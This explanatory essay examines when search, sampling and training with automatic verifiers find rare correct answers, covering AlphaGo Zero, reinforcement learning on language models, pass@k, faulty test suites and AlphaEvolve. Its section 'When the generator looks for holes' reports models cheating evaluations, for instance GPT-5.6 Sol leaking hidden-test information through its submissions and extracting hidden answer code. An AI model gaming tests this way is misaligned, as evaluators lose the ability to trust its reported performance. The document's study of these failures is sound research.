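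Habryka's scepticism about distillation therefore looks partly right. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength still came from the search, which has to run again for every move. But the network alone, which started from random play, became nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (rated 3,144), the program that beat the European champion in 2015. It never matched the search partly because the search improved whenever the network did.

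### When training pays for itself

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why the loop needs both search and a network. A search finds a strong move in one position, but its result doesn't carry over to other positions, while a network can generalise. Training the network lets future moves benefit from the computation spent on past searches. AlphaZero's Go training used 5,000 chips for 34 hours to generate games. In matches it used four chips for a minute per move. Ignoring differences between the chips, generating the training games took as much chip time as about 2.5 million match moves.

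Suppose that an attempt at some problem costs a cent, including the check, and one in a million succeeds. An answer then costs $10,000. If $10 million of training raises the success probability to one in ten, an answer costs ten cents, and training pays for itself after about 1,000 answers. In general, if training costs T, an attempt costs c, and training raises the success probability from p to q, the break-even number of answers is

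T / (c/p − c/q).

The number of answers needed for training to pay for itself hardly depends on how good the trained generator is. If the same $10 million had raised the success probability only to one in 100,000, each answer would still cost $1,000, but training would pay for itself after about 1,100 answers, because the first tenfold improvement provides 90% of the possible saving. Habryka doubted that the price of a right answer would usually fall close to the price of one attempt. He may be right, but training can be worth buying even if a right answer still costs far more than one attempt.

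The $10 million would also pay for a billion attempts without training, and about 1,000 of these would succeed. Someone who needs only a few hundred answers should therefore keep sampling instead of training.

Developers of language models face a similar choice between spending more on training and spending more on each answer. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that using 100 times as much computation per answer gives roughly the same gain as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. However, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, having more users spreads out the cost of training but not the cost of producing answers, which weakens the apparent case for spending more per answer.

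For example, suppose the original reinforcement learning cost $10,000 and an answer costs a cent. The developer can either spend $100 million on training or pay a dollar per answer. Training is cheaper if people want more than about 101 million answers, which a popular model could reach quickly. Ord would reply that the developer must first have the $100 million. He thinks developers could afford such increases in training spending only because they started from a very low base, and that further increases will soon be impractical.

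### Selecting answers and changing the generator

Picking the best of n answers changes what the user sees but leaves the generator as it was. We can calculate the most that this can achieve. Rank all the answers the generator might give from worst to best, and let u be an answer's place in the ranking, from 0 to 1. For an ordinary draw, every value of u is equally likely. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the original generator is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers, which gives the formula that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n:

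ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. If some answers tie, the divergence is smaller, so the formula gives an upper limit.

Choosing the best of 100 answers shifts the distribution of answers by at most 3.6 nats. For large n, each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats, or one bit, to this limit, and the generator has to produce all n samples for every query.

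Training can shift the distribution much further than selection can, without drawing n samples for each answer. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. If an untrained network chooses among them uniformly at random and a trained one is certain of its choice, their distributions differ by ln 250, or 5.5 nats, per move. Over 100 moves the difference is 552 nats, and selection would need about 10^240 samples to match it.

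Training can go this far because its gains can compound. Suppose a network learns to produce answers as good as the best of 100 from the original network, and the best of 100 new answers is so good that the original network would produce its equal 100 times more rarely still. Ten such rounds use only 1,000 samples but have the same effect as picking the best of 10^20 from the original network.

The second assumption is the hard one to satisfy. When someone guesses the input to a hash, the best-scoring 1% of guesses don't help them guess better in the next round. But in Go, a network that has learned slightly better moves also evaluates positions better, so its next search finds moves that the previous one would have missed.

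### Does training take language models beyond the base model?

Since AlphaGo Zero, developers have trained language models on mathematics and programming problems with automatically checked answers. This is a fairer test of Steinhardt's claim than Go, because the verifier usually checks only the finished answer and no opponent keeps the difficulty matched to the model's ability. Researchers agree that the trained models solve more problems on the first attempt. They disagree about whether the trained models can solve anything that the base model (the model before this training) could not solve with enough attempts.

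Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the base and trained models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt passed. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

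A made-up example shows how both can happen. A base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises the rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to 0.1%, because the model now more often uses the kind of reasoning that works on A. Average first-attempt success rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem is 96% for the base model and 56% for the trained model.

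Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible.

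They also argue that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, since the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers. This part of the evidence is thin because it comes from 16 answers by each model to just two competition problems.

The study also found that many problems the base model could solve with repeated sampling still needed repeated sampling after training. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's success rate with one attempt was always more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate with 256.

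Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace the limit to how a common algorithm, GRPO, learns. It samples a group of answers to each problem, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and adjusts the model according to each answer's advantage:

(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, every advantage is zero, and the problem has no effect on training beyond the computation it uses up.

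With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves half the time produces a mixture of successes and failures in 99% of groups. If the model solves it 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain only failures. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, all but about eight in a million groups contain only failures. A lone success in a group gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds, so the algorithm learns more from a rare success, but at these low rates most groups don't contain one. Habryka made essentially the same objection to training on approvals that almost never come.

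Cai and colleagues tried to get past this limit with help from a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem, then picked ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that were just too hard for it. They trained the model on the teacher's worked solutions to these problems, then applied GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

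A few worked solutions therefore seem to help a lot, but the verifier doesn't provide them. This fits an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that a model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Such examples aren't available when nobody knows how to write the plan being sought.

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, challenges Yue and colleagues' conclusion more directly. Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got, and that the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. Much longer training may therefore change Yue and colleagues' result, a possibility they had left open.

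Part of the disagreement is about what "can't solve" means. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 97% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training then raises its success rate to 10%, the problem looks newly solvable, although training has only made a rare answer common. That would still be very useful for finding rare good plans.

The smallest success probability that training can start from therefore matters more than whether an answer was strictly absent from the base model. Experiments by Yue and Cai and their colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly helps with problems that the model already solves within a few hundred attempts, which is about eight bits of selection, far less than 33. But these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest AI companies train on a much bigger scale.

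AlphaGo Zero started with a network that played at random, so reinforcement learning in general isn't limited to what the starting network can already do. Its advantage over these language models was a search that improved on almost every move the network proposed. Researchers are now trying to give language models something similar, as in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which builds on expert iteration.

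### How little each attempt teaches

A single pass or fail at the end of a long attempt gives a language model far less information per token than pretraining does. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that DeepSeek-R1 got less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on competition mathematics problems, which took it about 12,000 tokens each to answer. He puts most of pretraining at about three bits per token. An attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or more might use a million tokens.

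Ord notes that scoring partial success could narrow the gap, though he doubts that a model would extract more than a few useful bits from each attempt. The gap doesn't by itself explain why reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the computation to match a hundredfold increase in computation per answer. If every bit took 10,000 times as much computation as in pretraining, every improvement would need 10,000 times as much too, but the proportional increase needed to get from one level to the next would stay the same.

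Reinforcement learning's successes also need explaining, because game results carry little information. A record of who won each of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games would fit in about 600 kilobytes. At three bits per token, pretraining gets that much information from about a dozen novels. AlphaGo Zero's searches used the results and the rules of Go to produce far more detailed training targets, but only the rules came from outside the program.

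Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces great depth in a narrow area and little breadth. He points out that one DeepMind agent was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. If he is right, the break-even calculation should count only answers to problems very similar to the training problems. For example, it would include a thousand Go positions but might not include a thousand unrelated research plans.

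### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a claim close to Steinhardt's. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means five things:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
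- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The conditions on speed and parallel checking require a verifier that is easy to run. Agreement and accuracy require more than that, but Steinhardt's opening comment already assumed them when it supposed that we can tell good plans from bad. Only ranking adds a new requirement, which is a graded signal. Reversing a hash meets the other four conditions perfectly, yet no known method can do it. Wei could reply that it isn't "possible to solve", but if every task that training has so far failed to solve counts as impossible, no failure could be evidence against the law.

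Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. This evidence has the same weakness as Steinhardt's appeal to the problems people encounter in machine learning. A benchmark on which every system scored zero for years would attract little interest, so the popular ones tend to be those where some attempts succeed.

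He also concedes that most benchmarks don't meet the fifth condition, since an answer is simply right or wrong, but says that averaging over many examples can give a continuous score. That works when a model solves some of the examples, but if it fails them all, the average is zero and doesn't show which failure was closest to correct.

None of Wei's five conditions concerns the generator. AlphaGo Zero had a fast and exact verifier, but it also had an opponent at its own level from the first game, and it taught itself to rank unfinished positions. Even if a task meets the first four conditions, a generator with a success probability of 10^-10 may have nothing to learn from.

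Wei suggests making checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. With an answer key, anyone can immediately check an answer to a competition problem. An unsolved problem has no key, but a developer can train a model on solved problems and hope that the skill carries over.

His favourite example of guess-and-check, Google's AlphaEvolve, instead works on one problem at a time, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. This problem meets all five conditions, because a hexagon that is slightly too big is better than one that is much too big.

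## Sampling programs until the tests pass

Programming meets most of Wei's conditions. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This often takes only seconds, and a data centre can run thousands of suites at once. Language models sometimes write working programs, so a developer can keep sampling programs from a model until one passes. Researchers have measured the success probability and price of an attempt. They have also found that programs that don't work sometimes pass the tests, which is a serious problem when good programs are rare.

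### Measuring success over many attempts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with about eight tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one program passed all the tests on 70.2% of the problems.

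The standard measure for such results is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs is correct, averaged over the problems. For a single problem, it equals coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^k. On one of the harder HumanEval problems, Codex succeeded with probability 0.005, so pass@100 for that problem is 39%.

In practice p is unknown. If we draw n programs, count the c that pass, and use c/n in place of p, our estimate of pass@k will be too low on average. Suppose p is 1/2 and we draw two programs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 3/4. Both fail a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of 0. Exactly one passes half the time, giving 1 − (1/2)², or 3/4. Both pass a quarter of the time, giving 1. The average estimate is 5/8.

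Chen and colleagues avoid the bias by calculating how likely a random choice of k of the n programs is to include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the example this estimate is 0 when both programs fail and 1 otherwise, which averages to the correct 3/4. If one program in ten passes, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 1/2, because the correct program is as likely to be among the five chosen as among the five left out. Using c/n would have given 41%.

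Pass@k assumes that somebody can pick out the correct program. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and using the tests to choose among 100 attempts raised this to 77.5%. Choosing the program whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average raised it only to 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on the tests.

### From one attempt to 250

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew many more samples, up to 10,000 per problem, on two sets of mathematics word problems, one set of formal proofs and one set of competitive programming problems. They also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports and requests from open-source software projects, where the model edits the project's code and the project's tests check the result. Each of these attempts is a long exchange between the model and a set of tools, so they made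 at most 250 attempts per problem.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. These models are now out of date, but the experiment still shows what sampling alone can do, because the attempts were independent.

The gains depended on the model's initial ability. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none with 10,000 attempts.

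Brown and colleagues also found that five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for less money. The DeepSeek attempts cost $0.0072 each, or $10.80 in total, and solved 29.6% of the issues. The Claude attempts cost $0.17 each, or $51 in total, and solved 26.7%.

But the price of each further success rose quickly. At $0.0072 an attempt, trying all 300 issues once cost about 4.5 cents per issue solved. The next four attempts at each issue cost about 21 cents per additional issue solved, and the 245 after that cost about $6.70. Stopping work on an issue once an attempt passes would save some of this money. These are still low prices for fixing a bug, which is why a 1% chance of success seldom worries programmers.

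The 56% counts any wrong program that passed the tests as a success, because Brown and colleagues used the same tests to pick the program and to score it. On problems without automatic tests, they chose answers by majority vote or by the highest score from a reward model, and the extra samples barely helped. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mathematics benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

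### Why the average improves so slowly

In Brown and colleagues' results, the failure rate across a whole benchmark often shrank only as a power law in the number of attempts k, roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the failure rate. This is puzzling because the failure rate on a single problem, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. With p at 10%, it is 0.003% after 100 attempts.

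In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) first checked that individual problems behave as the formula predicts. They used the Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and other researchers' attempts to get several AI systems to comply with 159 harmful requests by trying many variations of each. The failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts on each problem and request. The power law therefore had to come from averaging over problems with different values of p.

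A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose that the problems' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

After 100 attempts about 1% of the problems remain unsolved, and after 1,000 attempts about 0.1%. The chance that any given problem is still unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the average across problems falls only as 1/k. This is because almost all the failures remaining after k attempts are on problems where a single attempt succeeds with probability around 1/k or less.

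More generally, the exponent depends on how many problems have a very small p. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), then the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and so is the failure rate when k is large. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild assumptions, the converse, that a power law in the average failure rate implies this density near p = 0. This also explains why the failure rate for one model, Llama 3 8B, fell faster than any power law. Attempts on that model succeeded on every harmful request within the sampling budget, so it had no such concentration of requests near p = 0.

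They also used the idea to forecast, by fitting a curve to the distribution of p and calculating the exponent from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this gave about a tenth of the error of fitting the failure rates directly. But it relies on guessing the distribution's shape for values of p below one divided by the number of samples drawn, where nobody has seen a success.

The smooth curve shows that more sampling keeps solving harder problems at a predictable rate across a large benchmark. Someone in Steinhardt's position could easily misread it as evidence that a particular unsolved problem is close to being solved. After 10,000 failures, p for that problem is probably below about one in 3,000, and it could be 10^-10 or zero.

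The tail also has a large effect on the number of attempts needed. By the ratio in *Cost-of-Pass*, a correct answer to a problem takes 1/p attempts on average. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 1/p across problems is infinite, and the same is true whenever b is at most 1. On a real benchmark the average is finite as long as every p is above zero, but a handful of the hardest problems can account for almost all the attempts. A developer who limits the attempts on each problem can get most of the benefit with a small fraction of the total. This doesn't help someone who needs to solve one particular problem, such as finding a cure for a specific disease.

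### Sampling ideas instead of programs

Repeated sampling also wastes attempts when a model keeps making the same mistake. *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a program's success depends on the idea behind it. GPT-4o-mini wrote five sketches, short plain-language descriptions of a solution, for each of 75 competitive programming problems. It then wrote 25 programs for each sketch.

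The success rates on these problems were spread widely between 0 and 100%, but grouping the programs by sketch moved the rates towards the two ends. Programs from a good sketch mostly passed and programs from a bad one mostly failed, so the model's difficulty was usually finding the right idea, not writing the code. In a related experiment, even a ten-token description of a correct solution made the model much more likely to succeed.

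Suppose, as an extreme case, that one sketch in ten is right, that programs from a right sketch always pass, and that programs from a wrong one never do. Any single program then has a 10% chance of passing. If we write 25 programs from one sketch, the chance that at least one passes is still 10%, but if we write one program from each of 25 independent sketches, it is 93%.

Wang and colleagues built a search method, PlanSearch, on this principle. The model first writes roughly three to six observations about the problem. The software gives these back to the model singly and in pairs, each time asking for further observations based on them. The model turns each set of observations into a strategy, then writes a second strategy after being told that the first is wrong. Finally, it turns the strategies into pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) and then into programs, usually 300 to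 400 per problem.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% of recent problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark with one ordinary attempt, 55.6% with 200 ordinary attempts, and 77.0% with 200 attempts from PlanSearch. PlanSearch's first attempt was often slightly worse than an ordinary one, because PlanSearch spreads its attempts over more ideas and so makes fewer with the most promising one. It uses more computation per program, but it still solved more problems than ordinary sampling when the computing budget was large enough.

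This partly supports Steinhardt's view. A model stuck on one wrong idea is failing for the kind of structural reason that worried Habryka, yet using different prompts removed much of the problem without any training. But the sketch experiment excluded every problem that the model never solved, so we can't learn from it whether varied ideas help when the model can't produce a correct one.

### When the tests pass a wrong program

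So far we have treated the tests as correct. Let f be the false-accept rate, the chance that a wrong program passes, and assume that correct programs always pass. A random program is correct and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that a program is correct, given that it passed, is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 1% of wrong programs pass the tests (f = 1%) and we draw 10,000 programs. If 1% of programs drawn are correct (p = 1%), about 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. All the correct ones pass, but so do about 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted programs are correct. If p is 0.01%, about one correct program and 100 wrong ones pass, so about 1% of the accepted programs are correct.

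| Success probability | Chance an accepted program is correct, f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10^-10 | one in a billion | one in 100 million | one in a million |

More sampling makes it more likely that some program passes, but each program that passes is still just as likely to be wrong. Wrong programs that pass can also end the search early and make it look more efficient than it is. If one program in ten billion is correct (p = 10^-10) and 1% of wrong programs pass (f = 1%), the search ends after about 100 draws, almost certainly with a wrong program, whereas finding a correct one would take about ten billion.

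The formula is easier to interpret as odds. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, where f is the false-accept rate, so a test suite with f = 1% supplies at most 6.6 bits of selection. In a 33-bit search, f has to be about one in ten billion for a candidate that passes to have even odds of being good. A test for plans as rare as Steinhardt's therefore has to be nearly perfect, and human judges will struggle to provide one because they also make mistakes.

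Adding tests helps if they catch different errors. Five independent tests that each pass 1% of wrong programs would together pass one in ten billion. But a wrong program that passes one weak test often passes others for the same reason. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to write a program that returns the positive numbers from a list. The program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed because the tests contained only whole numbers, and more tests of that kind would not have caught the error.

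### How soon to stop sampling

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of simple problems. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with much more extensive tests. For each model, they drew at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

Weaker models wrote fewer correct programs, and a larger share of their accepted programs were wrong. This limits their accuracy no matter how many programs they sample. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Then 83% of its accepted programs are right, so it can never match a strong model that is right 90% of the time on the first attempt. On both benchmarks, some models were below GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy even with unlimited sampling.

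They then penalized mistakes. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost points, and finding no passing program scored zero. The number of attempts did not affect the score. When the penalty was four points, the best policy for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted was to stop after at most five attempts. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

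If a wrong program loses four times as many points as a correct one earns, accepting a program is worthwhile only when it has a more than 80% chance of being correct. By the formula, when f = 1%, this requires p to be above 3.8%. On problems with a smaller p, accepting a program loses points on average.

The risk grows with the number of attempts because the problems differ, even though every accepted program on a given problem is equally likely to be right. If p is 50% on half of the problems and 0.1% on the other half, with f = 1% throughout, the first few attempts settle nearly all the easy problems, and 99% of the programs accepted there are correct. After that, almost every acceptance comes from a hard problem, where 91% of accepted programs are wrong. The long tail of problems with small p is therefore why extra sampling both takes a lot of computation and gives unreliable results.

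The exact stopping points are only a rough guide, because the false accepts came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, and the best number of attempts differed a lot between models at low penalties. The ceiling applies much more generally because it follows from the formula. It also makes Brown and colleagues' comparison of weak and strong models harder to interpret, since that comparison used no second, stricter set of tests.

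### Tests that reject correct work

A test suite can also fail a correct program, which does little harm unless τ, the chance that a correct program passes, is close to zero. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 competitive programming problems had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests, in some cases because a problem allowed several answers and the tests accepted only one. For 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, rerunning the tests on the same program could give a different result.

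On some problems τ is practically zero. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues from a set of 500 that OpenAI had helped select for quality in 2024. Its model o3 hadn't consistently solved these 138 in 64 runs. Engineers judged that 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set, had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited issues the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned.

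In one case the tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A model could fix the problem perfectly and still fail because it chose another name. Sampling more programs helps only if one of them happens to use the right name, which has little to do with programming skill.

A model can also already know the name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some of the issues or their original fixes, evidently because they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that the auditors thought almost impossible to solve. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro.

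OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

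### Tests that accept wrong work

The same audits provide much less information about false accepts. OpenAI chose the SWE-bench Verified issues because a model kept failing them, which is a good way to find overly strict tests but not lax ones. The SWE-bench Pro audit did look for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The two reviews differed most on this category, which suggests that lax tests are hard to spot. These figures are shares of tasks with lax tests, not false-accept rates, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

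*SWE-ABS* (2026) divides the weaknesses into two kinds: tests that never run the code a fix changes, and tests that run it but check only superficial behaviour. It finds the second kind by writing plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated tests to look for differences in behaviour between accepted fixes from three leading tools and the developers' own fixes. Both methods help improve a benchmark, but they start from a known correct fix, which someone searching for a new program doesn't have.

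Reviews by the people who maintain the software provide more direct evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

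If 60% of a model's contributions pass and half of those are unacceptable, then 30% are good and 70% are bad. The tests have passed 30 of every 70 bad ones, so f would be 43% by the maintainers' standard. That standard is demanding, since maintainers can reject working code for being badly written. METR also notes that the AI systems had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. Still, a test that passes 43% of bad contributions supplies only 1.2 bits of selection. It works tolerably well for a model that is right 30% of the time, but it would be almost worthless for finding a one-in-a-million good program.

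### When the generator looks for holes

The false-accept rate f depends on the generator as well as the tests, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the tests. A model that looks for ways round a test can have a much higher f than one that makes ordinary mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. The copied code presumably worked, but copying it doesn't show that a model can fix a new bug, for which no finished fix exists.

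METR (2026) ran into a more serious version of this in June, when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On its standard setup, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

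The result depends enormously on how one scores these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The last is far beyond the range its tasks can measure, and discarding the cheating left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. From other benchmark scores and the general trend, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

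Cheating matters most on tasks where honest success is rare. Suppose a model solves a task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and fools the tests once in 100. Someone who samples until the tests pass will get a cheat about 99% of the time, the same as with ordinary errors at f = 1%. A stronger model may solve the task more often, but it may also get better at fooling the tests, and training it on test results rewards both. METR's usual rule avoids the problem only for cheating that its staff and tools can recognise. Any cheating they missed in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts would have counted towards the 11.3 hours.

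## Open problems in mathematics

A computer can check a fully written-out proof almost without error, whereas tests can pass a wrong program. Attempts to solve open problems also succeed extremely rarely, and some problems remain unsolved after decades of trying. Mathematics is therefore closer than programming to the situation in Steinhardt's first comment, where the verifier is sound and the generator hardly ever succeeds.

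Mathematicians use two kinds of automatic checker. Some problems require finding an object, such as a large set of points with some property. A short program can confirm that the object has the property and score it, for example by its size. Most problems require a proof of a general statement. A computer can check a proof written in the language of a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Lean, the best-known proof assistant today, only accepts or rejects a finished proof, while a scoring program can also rank failed attempts.

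### Evolving programs against a score

In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind built FunSearch, which used a language model to look for better constructions. One of their test problems was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which makes 6,561 points. Three points lie on a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be, and the largest then known in eight dimensions had 496 points.

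The model didn't write lists of points. It wrote short functions that give each point a priority, and a fixed program then went through the points from highest priority to lowest, keeping each one that didn't complete a line. The search repeated three steps:

- The software put a few of the best functions so far into a prompt.
- The model wrote a new function meant to improve on them.
- The fixed program ran the new function and counted the points it kept. If the function ran without errors, the software stored it with that score.

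After roughly a million functions, one of them produced a cap set of 512 points.

Repeated sampling can't explain the search's success. A million independent draws supply about 20 bits of selection, and there are about 2^2,587 ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 points. Nobody knows how many of those choices are cap sets, so the selection needed could be well below 2,587 bits, but it is surely far above 20. The search succeeded because of how its designers set up the problem. Every function that runs produces a cap set, so even a poor function gets a score that the next round can build on. Short functions also describe only fairly regular sets, and the known large cap sets are highly regular.

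AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves entire programs instead of one short function. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system then repeatedly prompts language models for changes, scores the results and stores only the top-ranked correct programs. Keeping only the highest scorers would soon fill the store with near-copies of one program, so the system can evolve several separate populations or keep good programs of different lengths and complexity.

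DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples from its language models, where FunSearch had used millions. This roughly thousandfold reduction, equivalent to about ten bits of selection, came from a better generator and search rather than a better test.

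In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It found the best known construction in most cases and a better one in several. On famous conjectures that a single counterexample would refute, it found no counterexample, but usually found the constructions that mathematicians already thought were best. The mathematician Terence Tao, a coauthor, wrote on his blog that it also struggled with analytic number theory, for example with designing weights for approximations to the prime number theorem, even when experts gave it hints.

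The failures on famous conjectures are hard to interpret because the conjectures may be true. A scoring program can confirm a counterexample, but failed searches cannot prove that none exists. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that this problem affects whole benchmarks. For example, a solution in FrontierMath: Open Problems must be an object that a program can check, and the benchmark's makers estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of that form.

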